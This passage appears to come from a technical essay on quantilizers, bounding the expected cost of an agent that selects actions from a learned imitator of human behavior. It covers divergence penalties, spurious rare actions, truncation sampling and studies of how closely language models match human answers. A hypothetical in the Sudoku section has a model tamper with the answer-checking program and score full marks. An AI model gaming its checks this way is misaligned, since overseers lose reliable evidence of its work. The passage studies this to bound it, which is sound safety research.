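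Chi-squared divergence restricts large ratios more tightly than reverse KL because it counts the ratio itself, while reverse KL counts only its logarithm. Raising a ratio from a thousand to a million only doubles its logarithm. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both as penalties on an agent's divergence from its base policy. One test used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well under a model of human preferences. They treated a large preference model as the true objective and a smaller one as the score. The base policy's true reward was 16.37, and an agent trained without a penalty got 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the agent got 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. KL did better in a simulation of pandemic policy, where its best agent scored −10.24 and the best chi-squared agent scored −10.68. These results are only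 indirect evidence about an imitator that strays from people, because they concern an agent that strays from a known base policy.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order, to make a similar comparison. At infinite order, the divergence depends on the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the base distribution's, and an agent that trades off its score against this divergence behaves like a quantilizer. At lower orders, the agent may make some actions much more probable than the base distribution does.

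A designer can also relax the condition by ignoring differences that don't affect cost. If a hundred phrasings of the same advice are equally harmless, the expected cost under M depends only on their total probability. The imitator may use one phrasing a thousand times as often as people do without loosening the bound, as long as the group's total probability is close to the human total. The same applies to any action the designer knows to be harmless. But a quantilizer is most useful when the designer can't list the harmful actions, and then it is hard to tell which differences are safe to ignore.

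All of these relaxations depend on C. For example, Sriraman and Block judge a language model by its win rate, the probability that its response beats one drawn from a reference model, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate lies between 0 and 1, so a disastrous response counts no more heavily than any other loss. This makes a small probability of large error tolerable for their purpose, but not for a trading agent whose rare errors could crash a market.

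### When cost has no maximum

Without a maximum cost, the imitator's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most R times the human one only if M(a)/H(a) is at most R for every action a. If the ratio exceeds R for even one action that people sometimes take, and only that action is harmful, the expected cost under M is more than R times the human one.

An imitation error can greatly raise a quantilizer's expected cost and still be tiny by other measures. Suppose people take a certain action once in a trillion choices and the imitator takes it once in a million, with all other actions in the same proportions to each other as in human behavior. Forward KL is about 0.000001 nats, reverse KL about 0.000013 nats and total variation distance about 0.000001. If people's expected cost is 0.000001 and comes entirely from this action, each occurrence has a cost of a million, and the imitator's expected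 cost is 1. If the action also scores best, a quantilizer that samples from the imitator with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of 100, which is a million times the bound for true humans.

The chi-squared result covers this case correctly. Both χ²(M||H) and σ are about 1, so the cost bound is about 100. But the designer has to know σ. In a record of a billion human choices, the action would probably not appear, and the average cost and its standard deviation would both seem to be zero. Ordinary records therefore can't establish that the variance is finite, so the designer has to argue for that from knowledge of the task.

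Reverse KL requires a stronger assumption about rare harms. A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, states that for any λ above zero

expected cost under M ≤ (KL(M||H) + ln E_H[e^(λ × cost)])/λ,

where E_H is an average over H. The right-hand side is finite for some λ only if the probability of a large cost falls off at least roughly exponentially as the cost grows. Statisticians call such a distribution light-tailed. If cost is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability falls off more slowly, an imitator can have a tiny reverse KL and still an arbitrarily large expected cost. It only has to move a little probability to a sufficiently extreme event.

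Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same dependence when they studied the KL penalty in RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error in the learned reward is light-tailed, optimal policies under a looser penalty can reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model. They searched for extreme outputs in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warned that heavy-tailed quantities are common in real applications, so future rewards may behave differently. They measured only reward models, so a designer can't assume that the harms people cause are light-tailed too.

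In some tasks the designer can impose a maximum cost. A trading agent with a fixed account and no ability to borrow can't lose more than the account holds, so C can be set to the account balance, and the result with R and δ applies to the owner's losses. But the balance doesn't limit the harm to everyone else if the agent's trades start a panic.

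## Training the imitator and the rare-action errors it leaves

Whether an imitator satisfies the conditions on R and δ depends largely on how its developers train it. Behavior cloning tends to assign some probability to actions people never take, and these errors can invalidate the cost bound. Adversarial training, the main alternative, tends to miss some of the actions people do take. Developers can also delete an imitator's least probable actions after training, but this doesn't reliably separate actions people never take from those they take rarely.

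### How likelihood training produces spurious mass

Behavior cloning barely penalizes an imitator for giving a little probability to an action nobody takes, but the loss is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to an action a person does take. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that a language model therefore gets a lower loss by putting a little probability on every word, unless it has learned exactly which words people never use in a given context.

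The best probability to set aside for unrecorded actions is the rate at which people will take them. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is the share of records whose action appears exactly once. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) applied this estimate to web text in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They found a significant chance that the next sequence of three or more words would be new, even after more than ten million sequences.

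Suppose 300 of 10,000 recorded business plans appear only once, so about 3% of future plans will be new. A well-trained imitator then gives about 3% of its probability to unrecorded plans. If people would carry out only one in ten of the plausible unrecorded plans, and the imitator can't distinguish these from the rest, 2.7% goes to spurious plans that no one would carry out. The real ones share the other 0.3%, a tenth of what they should have. If the spurious plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects only from them.

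The usual architecture also rules out a probability of exactly zero. A language model computes its probabilities by exponentiating a score for each word in its vocabulary (the softmax function), and an exponential is never zero. If 50,000 unsuitable words each score 15 points below the one suitable word, each gets a probability of about 0.0000003, but together they get 1.5%. Training keeps lowering their scores, but the average reduction in a score is proportional to M(a) − H(a), so it shrinks as the probability falls.

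Removing every mistake from the data would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often a model fitted only to valid statements generates invalid ones. They use the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of invalid output is at least

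2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements/possible errors) − calibration gap,

where the calibration gap is a mismatch in total probability that they argue is small after ordinary training. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier erred 10% of the time and the calibration gap were 0.01, at least 18.7% of the model's statements would be wrong. When 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

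A model that always answered "I don't know" or only repeated its training text would make no such errors. But it would give zero probability to most new things people say, so its loss on new data would be infinite.

### Adversarial training and lost human actions

A model that is too simple for the data can also average common actions into ones people almost never take. Suppose half of all drivers steer about 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer about 20 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the imitator can only produce a single bell curve, its loss is lowest when the curve is centered straight ahead, toward the obstacle, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. The imitator then steers within 10 degrees of straight ahead 38% of the time, while people do so about three times in ten million. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections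 to Adversarial Methods* (2020) warns that this averaging, typical of forward KL, can be dangerous.

Fitting the same bell curve by reverse KL centers it on one side. The imitator then steers left, say, twice as often as people do and almost never steers right. Its likelihood ratio never exceeds 2, so the cost bound is only twice as high as for true humans. Omitting half of human behavior therefore raises the bound far less than adding a route into the obstacle.

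Developers can't compute reverse KL directly because they don't know H(a). Adversarial methods instead train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the imitator's behavior from the recorded behavior, and reward the imitator when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for human. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that one such method, AIRL, minimizes reverse KL. Papers disagree on how to classify the best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). That paper groups it with methods that concentrate on the most common behavior, while *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) groups it with methods that tend to cover all of the behavior.

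According to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares M and H with their average and treats them symmetrically. Adding an action with probability 0.01 that people never take increases the divergence by 0.0035 nats, and so does dropping a human action of the same probability. Relative to dropped actions, GAIL therefore penalizes invented actions more heavily than behavior cloning does, but less heavily than reverse KL does.

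In practice, GAIL can leave out much of what the expert does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Cloning for Stabilized Imitation Learning via ADMM*, trained imitators on a simulated reaching task with four targets. The expert visited all four about equally, but the GAIL imitator mostly visited one. If it had visited only that target, it would have chosen it about four times as often as the expert did, making R about 4 for the choice of target. Behavior cloning didn't reproduce the expert's proportions either.

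A discriminator is also limited by its sample size. If it compares 10,000 human actions with 10,000 of the imitator's, a spurious action with a probability of 0.00001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Adversarial training therefore does little to correct errors that rare, unless the discriminator can recognize them because they resemble more common errors.

### Objectives between imitation and maximization

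Developers can also train the selecting agent directly, with a reward for its score and a penalty for moving away from the imitator. With the Rényi divergences described earlier, the agent maximizes

expected score − γ × D(Q||M),

where D is the divergence and γ is the weight on the penalty. A very large γ produces an imitator, and a γ near zero produces a maximizer.

The order of the divergence determines how much the agent amplifies small errors in M. At order 1, D is KL(Q||M), and the best agent gives each action a probability proportional to M(a)e^(score/γ). Suppose γ = 1 and a spurious action with a probability of 0.00001 scores 10 points above every other action. The exponential multiplies its weight by about 22,000 relative to the others, so the agent takes it 18% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which corresponds to infinite order, would take it at most 0.01% of the time.

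An agent trained at infinite order would only approximate a quantilizer, because training estimates the penalty from the largest ratio in a batch of the agent's own actions. An action the agent takes once in 1,000 choices is missing from about 90% of batches of 100, so the agent can exceed the cap on such actions and usually go unpenalized.

One commenter on quantilizers suggested a different way to enforce the cap, which doesn't require a model of the costs. A second system sees an action and can bet that it came from the agent and not from the base distribution. Suppose each is equally likely to be the source, and the bettor wins 1 if it is right and loses 1/q if it is wrong. By betting on every action in a set A, it wins on average half of

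Q(A) − M(A)/q.

No set of actions offers a profit if Q(A) is at most M(A)/q for every set, which is the condition a quantilizer satisfies.

This game could use real people's actions instead of the imitator's. The largest value of Q(A) − H(A)/q would then serve as a δ for the agent itself, and the agent's expected cost would be at most 1/q times the human cost, plus δC. But the bettor would have to find the set of actions that gives this largest value. At q = 0.01 a lost bet loses 100, so betting is profitable only on actions that people take less than a hundredth as often as the agent does. For rare actions, the bettor would need a very large number of human records to tell whether this is true.

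### When the model can't do what people do

Some errors come from limits on what a model can do, and a better objective won't remove them. In the earlier Sudoku example, the AI usually fills in the grid wrongly when it imitates a person, because it can't solve the puzzle the way people do.

Such an inability can also make selection more dangerous. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and tamper with the program that checks the answer once in 10,000 attempts. An imitator solves it only 0.1% of the time and tampers 0.4% of the time. Solving and tampering both get full marks. At q = 0.005, a quantilizer built on the imitator tampers 80% of the time. One built on the true human distribution would tamper about 0.01% of the time, because honest solutions would outnumber tampering 9,000 to 1.

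The R/q result covers this case. The imitator tampers 40 times as often as people do, so R is at least 40. If tampering costs 1, the bound is 40 × 200 × 0.0001 = 0.8, which equals the agent's expected cost. But a designer who checked only for invented actions might miss the danger, because most of the difference between 0.01% and 80% comes from honest solutions the imitator can't produce.

A looser penalty would let the agent solve the puzzle by its own method, which would require making some grids far more probable than they are under the imitator. The designer could then no longer be sure that the agent solves the puzzle as a person would.

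### Measurements of rare probabilities in language models

Nobody knows the true probability of a human sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues tested language models on an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. The language was the output of a GPT-2 model they had trained on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They trained new models on a million of its sentences, then compared the probabilities the new models assigned to 500,000 others with the true ones.

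The new models gave most of these test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was largest for the rarest sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement leveled off. To find which sentences received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues created 15 million mostly ill-formed sentences by altering the test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions each. The model gave the heavily altered sentences too much probability.

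This matches the business-plan example's prediction that real but rare actions lose probability to spurious ones. The models were small by current standards, but they had the same general design as the model that generated the language, which should have made that language easier to learn than human text. Gibberish is unlikely to be a quantilizer's worst problem unless the score rewards it. Plausible-looking errors, such as wrong birthdays, are more likely to score well.

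*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied models with up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. For a perfect imitator, the average of −ln M is the same on its own output as on human text. The base models had a higher average on their own output, which therefore contained more words to which they gave low probability. In the newer model families, the gap shrank roughly as the −0.13 power of model size for prose and the −0.35 power for code. If those trends continued, reducing the gap tenfold would take a model about 50 million times as large for prose and 700 times as large for code.

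They attribute the slow improvement to the many items that appear only once in the training data. In their simplified model, the chance of generating such an item is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples and α measures how steeply frequency falls with rank. Prose has an α close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls as the data grows, because new data keeps bringing in new rare items. Their code data has an α of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The measured gap is an average over all words, so it can't be used to determine how probable any particular harmful action is, but it does suggest that larger models alone will not remove the problem.

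### Truncation as a repair

Most systems that generate text already delete part of the tail. Truncation sampling sets the probabilities of some words to zero at each step and divides the others by Z, the total probability of the words it keeps. Hewitt and colleagues describe this as an attempt to undo the smoothing that training adds. They model the imitator as

M = λH + (1 − λ)U,

where U is close to uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. The earlier imitator with 2% spurious actions has this form if λ = 0.98 and the spurious actions are spread evenly. With 50,000 words and a λ of at least 0.8, uniform noise gives no word more than 0.000004, so any word above that threshold must be one that people use.

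Common truncation rules use different cutoffs. Top-p keeps the most probable words until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps words with at least a set fraction of the top word's probability, and a fixed minimum keeps every word above one threshold. These rules can also apply to whole actions. The probabilities below, for a clerk processing an invoice, are made up.

| Action | Probability under H | Probability under M |
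|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Query the amount | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Ask for a second signature | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Report suspected fraud | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Pay into the wrong account | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 meaningless actions, in total | 0 | 0.014 |

The next table shows what each rule does to this imitator. The last column assumes that the spurious actions score best.

| Rule | Human probability lost | Spurious mass left | Factor applied to the rest (1/Z) | Quantilizer's chance of a spurious action at q = 0.01 |
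|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0 | 1.55% | 1 | 100% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0 | 0.56% | 1.010 | 56% |
| Fixed minimum of 0.0003 | 0 | 0.15% | 1.014 | 15% |
| Fixed minimum of 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.015 | 15% |
| Min-p, 1% of the top action | 1.0% | 0 | 1.022 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.0% | 0 | 1.053 | 0 |

A fixed minimum probability of 0.0003 removes all the meaningless actions and keeps every human one, as the smoothing model predicts. But no cutoff can remove the payment into the wrong account while keeping the fraud report, because the imitator assigns the wrong payment a higher probability. With top-p at 0.95, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.04, so the cost bound is nearly as good as it would be for true humans, but the agent can only pay invoices.

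The same thing happens with real models. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including "was". After "Donald", top-p allows only "Trump". Their own rule lowers the threshold when many words are plausible, and it allows other names after "Donald". But after a list of countries and their capitals, their rule also allows words that break the pattern, while top-p allows only the correct capital.

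Uniform noise is the easiest kind to remove. Other errors can be far more probable than the threshold of 0.000004. If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, for example, it may give each date a probability of about 0.0027, almost 700 times the threshold. The 364 wrong dates then have the same probability as the right one, so no threshold can separate them. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes a truncation rule based on a sharp drop in the scores, notes that any aggressive truncation may delete a correct answer whose probability is indistinguishable from noise. In the Sudoku example, a cutoff of 0.002 would delete the correct grid and keep the tampering.

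In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a language model mixes valid and invalid words when it ranks possible next words. They ranked the words at one point in a story, completed the text after each, and had another language model judge whether the result was valid. They then kept only the words above a cutoff, trying every cutoff down to the 80,000th word. As they kept more words, the share that were valid fell sharply at first, while the share of all valid words that they kept rose slowly. When they compared nine model sizes and required 80% of the kept words to be valid, even the best cutoffs kept few valid words, and larger models didn't consistently do better. Validity is only a stand-in for human behavior, since people sometimes write ungrammatical sentences and never write most grammatical ones.

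Evidence that one sampling rule beats another mostly concerns the quality and variety of text. Human judges preferred Hewitt and colleagues' rule in 53% of comparisons with top-p, and preferred top-p in 40%. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the data behind similar claims for min-p and found no advantage over other rules in quality, variety or the trade-off between them. Neither result shows that a rule brings an imitator's rates of rare actions closer to human rates.

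Rescaling matters more when truncation applies to every word of a long plan. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each of 1,000 words, a surviving plan becomes 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000, times as probable. If everything removed was noise, rescaling restores the probability that human plans had lost to the noise. But if the imitator was accurate and the 1% removed was human behavior, the surviving plans are now about 23,000 times as probable as they are among people, and the R in the cost bound is about 23,000.

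## How closely language models now match human responses and actions

Imitators are easiest to compare with people in surveys and experiments, because many people choose from the same short list of options and researchers can count their choices. An imitator can match the average answer, the spread of answers, or the frequency of rare answers. Most tests of language models measure the average or the spread, but the quantilizer's cost bound depends mainly on rare actions.

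### Survey answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Each model had to predict the distribution of a group's answers, so the test covers spread as well as averages. Over about 13,500 test cases, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average total variation distance of 0.191 from the human answers. A guess that gives every option the same probability had a distance of 0.348, and ten models did worse.

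The models did best on opinions and self-descriptions, and less well on gambles and moral dilemmas, where people choose what to do. On questions about manipulative attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess. A designer would need accuracy on questions like these to estimate how often people behave badly. The models were also less accurate about particular groups than about whole populations. On questions chosen because groups disagree about them, scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

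In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, how Americans had answered 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center. The model had a distance of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess. Each Claude model's error was therefore a little over half that of a uniform guess, though the two models were tested on different questions.

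In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a second sample of people matched the first sample's answers more closely than any language model did. On a measure of how well two sets of answers match in distribution, the second sample scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90.

Training on survey data can bring a model much closer to human responses. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 169,000 answers to 174 questions. One version minimized forward KL, as behavior cloning does. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the answers of new respondents was 0.0075, which means its average total variation distance was at most about 0.12. On questions not in the training data, the divergence rose to 0.031, which means the average distance was at most about 0.25.

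This version had learned little about how groups differ. A rule that gave everyone the same distribution for each question did slightly better, with a divergence of 0.0071. The correlation between the group differences the model predicted and the real ones fell from 0.218 before training to 0.077. A designer might accept this model if H is the whole population, but couldn't rely on the same result if H is restricted to a vetted group.

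### Sampled answers and described answers

Chat models are pretrained models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. Hu and colleagues asked the chat models what percentage of people would choose each option. Chat models do much worse when researchers instead ask them to answer as one person at a time and then count the answers.

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two methods on three pretrained models and their chat-tuned versions. For the sampled answers, each model replied to an interviewer in its own words, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

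| Model | Sampled, pretrained | Sampled, chat-tuned | Described, pretrained | Described, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When sampled, the chat-tuned models were much further from people than the uniform guess (0.271) was. The pretrained models were about as far from people as the uniform guess, although their wrong answers tended to fall closer to the right ones on the survey's scale. Pretrained models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while chat-tuned models roughly doubled them.

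Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that chat models barely vary their answers. They gave GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked each one the same question 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Across 100 opinion questions, the distance from the Pew results was 0.46 for the sampled answers and 0.22 for the distributions the model described in a single reply. When they asked the model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies.

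The usual way to get more varied responses from a model is to raise the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities before it samples. But Jang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would sometimes need a temperature near 17 to produce a 70/30 split, and its developer allows at most 2.

They also traced the problem to the training that makes a chat model. OLMo-2's developers released a version from each training stage. After pretraining, the model's average distance from five simple target distributions was 0.236, and it rose at each later stage to reach 0.442. More training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original and 0.540 for the chat version.

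Hu and colleagues compared 13 pretrained models with their chat-tuned versions and found that chat tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and tuning lowered scores on the questions that divided them most.

If a quantilizer has a short list of actions, its designer can ask a chat model for percentages, use them as M, and make the draw with an ordinary random number generator. Nobody can list every possible business plan, so a quantilizer that chooses among written plans needs samples from the model or the probabilities it assigns to words. Pretrained models are better for that, but those in the table still have a distance of about 0.25 or more.

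Low variety in a model's answers loosens the cost bound only a little, as with the imitator that kept to one side of the obstacle. If a model always gives an answer that 40% of people give, the largest likelihood ratio is 2.5, but a quantilizer then has only one answer to select from.

### Matching the average and matching the spread

A model can predict the average answer well and still underestimate how much people's answers vary. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but its answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. Fine-tuning on earlier survey data raised the variance to 0.09, but a statistical test still detected differences between the distributions of the fine-tuned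 models' answers and people's on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored the average and the spread separately in *Beyond Averages*. They used unpublished data from 2010, in which 52 young Koreans said which instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under 12 promotions. Some of the ten models predicted the choice of brand well. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, came much closer to people's choices than a baseline that ignored the promotion and always gave the overall human distribution.

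No model beat this baseline on the number of packs. The comparison used Wasserstein distance, the average number of packs by which answers would have to shift to match the human distribution. The baseline's distance was 0.64 packs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.47 and GPT-5.2's was 1.97. A rule that always answered with the human average for each promotion would match the averages perfectly but have a distance of 2.67. Asking the models to reason before they answered made their distributions less like people's.

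Rewarding a model for guessing each person's answer can also narrow the spread of its answers. Suppose 60% of people choose one option, 30% another and 10% a third. A model that always gives the most popular answer is right 60% of the time. A perfect imitator, which gives the three answers in their human proportions, matches a randomly chosen person only 46% of the time. Ma and colleagues found this trade-off in Qwen3-4B. The version they rewarded for correct answers was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for the version trained on forward KL, but its divergence from the human distribution was about 14 times as large.

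In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that models can predict individuals better while matching the population worse. They tested eleven models on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to a Chinese company's stock collapse. When the models had no information about the respondents, their distances from the human responses ranged from 0.128 to 0.831, and larger models were not consistently closer.

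### Rare answers

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) breaks down errors across 206 answer options by how common each answer is among people, which few studies do. When the model chose answers directly, it almost never picked options of middling popularity and picked a few prominent ones too often. When the researchers collected probabilities instead, the errors were more even, but rare options kept a small positive probability whether or not people chose them.

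*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes the same error in simulated security surveys. The models reproduced the overall shape of the human answers but gave too much probability to rare options. Repeated runs produced almost identical distributions, so sampling noise doesn't explain the error.

The excess resembles the spurious probability mass that likelihood training leaves on unrecorded actions, although these researchers studied answers that people could choose from a list. The prompt can also add to the excess. Hu and colleagues asked chat models for whole-number percentages, so the smallest probability above zero was 1%. An option that one person in 10,000 would choose therefore got either a probability of zero or a likelihood ratio of at least 100. A designer could ask for decimals, but would then need evidence that the extra digits were accurate.

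Some models never do things that people occasionally do. In the noodle experiment, four of the ten models bought something under every promotion, while people declined to buy about 5% of the time.

Models can also err in how they combine answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared six models with respondents to the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Gemma 4 12B, Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B covered a narrower range of answer combinations than people did. On the American survey, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.5-9B tended to give combinations outside the human range. These combinations matter most for a quantilizer that selects whole plans.

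Surveys can't reveal every kind of spurious action, because respondents and models choose from options that a researcher wrote. A model that writes its own plans isn't limited to such a list, so it could plan actions that no person would take.

### Psychology experiments and Centaur

Psychology experiments usually test whether a change in the situation changes people's average response. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) repeated a survey experiment on how accurate people believe statements to be, using language models as the participants. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model.

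Centaur is a version of the language model Llama trained to predict human behavior in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. They trained it on Psych-101, a large collection of laboratory experiments.

Hu and colleagues used their benchmark to test how well Centaur generalizes beyond that data. Centaur scored 8.5 out of 100, compared with 1.2 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B it was made from, 16.6 for that Llama model's chat version, and 40.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Centaur preserved more of the spread in answers than the chat model did on questions that divided people, but the chat model did better where people agreed. Training on human choices therefore helped on new tasks, but not enough to bring the model close to human behavior.

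Critics of Centaur question whether it models cognition at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behavior without proposing a mechanism for it, and that the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system produces them the way people do.

The proof of the cost bound uses only probabilities, so the bound would hold for a perfect imitator even if its mechanism were entirely inhuman. The criticism matters when a designer has tested the imitator in some situations and wants to use it in others. If the model doesn't reach its choices the way people do, the designer has less reason to expect it to keep matching human behavior in the new situations.

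### Models of particular people

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one real person, using detailed information about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how closely twins' answers matched those of the people they represented, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. The twins averaged 0.748, so the detailed information added almost nothing to the 0.746 averaged by models that knew only the person's demographics. Random answers averaged 0.629.

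The twins' answers also correlated only about 0.20 with the differences between people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a megastudy of 19 preregistered studies with the same average correlation. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that twins in such a megastudy varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. More detail about each person helped the twins differ from each other in the right direction, but didn't reproduce the person's actual answers.

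These results are a reason not to use one person's behavior as a quantilizer's H, because a twin that answers much like an average member of its demographic group is only a rough model of that group.

### Chess moves and shopping clicks

Chess offers far more data on human actions than most jobs do. The Maia models learn from online games to predict human players' moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on mixed chess teams that is unrelated to the Centaur model, reports that Maia predicts more than half of human moves correctly, although a player has over 30 legal moves on average. *Matilda* (2026) calls the latest version, Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves.

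Imitating one chess player takes much more data from that player. According to *Matilda*, fine-tuning Maia on an individual's games improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 games. When Maia was fine-tuned on only about 1,000, the general model was often better. A newer method that starts from similar players can begin to predict an individual's moves from about 20 games.

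The standard score for these models is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's prediction is the move the person played. *Chessformer* (2026), the paper on Maia-3, uses a test set of 884,049 positions. A test that records only whether the top prediction was right doesn't measure spurious mass, however many positions it includes. A model could predict most moves correctly and still give a little probability to blunders that no player at that level would make.

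The training data also determines which human behavior the model imitates. Maia-3's developers discarded moves made under time pressure. If hurried players make different mistakes, the resulting H is the behavior of players who have enough time.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested whether Maia stays human-like in positions that might not have been in its training data. The researchers teamed it with a stronger engine, which led to unusual games. Maia still had most of the human habits they looked for, but not the known human bias against moving pieces backward.

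Online shopping is closer to the office work that a quantilizer might do. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 shoppers to test how well models predict each next action from the page and the earlier actions. Models without special training did badly, but fine-tuning improved them substantially. *Customer-R1* (2025) counts a prediction as correct only if every part of it matches the shopper's action, including any typed text.

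These scores measure how well a model predicts one shopper's next action, and don't compare how often people and models take each kind of action. *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset of 527 shopping sessions, reports that 6.4% of clicks were purchases and 1.8% were on filters. To find the likelihood ratio for purchases, a designer would have to let the imitator shop in the same situations and compare its purchase rate with 6.4%. The scores also leave out the errors that build up when a model continues from its own earlier actions, because each prediction starts from a real person's history.

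### Turning a measured distance into a cost bound

Total variation distance is the δ that the cost bound needs when R = 1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimBench, the bound is therefore

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under H + 0.191C)/q,

where C is the maximum cost. The figure of 0.191 is an average over questions, so the result limits the average cost over those questions and not the cost on any one of them. It also assumes that the quantilizer draws from the percentages the model describes. Survey answers have no real cost, so the next table uses the earlier made-up values of C = 1 and a human expected cost of 0.000001.

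| Imitator and task | δ at R = 1 | Bound at q = 0.5 | Bound at q = 0.2 | Bound at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sampled answers to Pew questions | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described answers on SimBench | 0.191 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, described answers to Pew questions | 0.142 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B after forward KL training, familiar questions | at most 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1 |

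A bound of 1 is the maximum cost, so none of these imitators has a useful bound at q = 0.1. The bound for true humans at that q would be 0.00001. Lowering an imitator's bound to about 0.01 at the same q would require a δ of 0.001, less than a hundredth of the lowest δ in the table.

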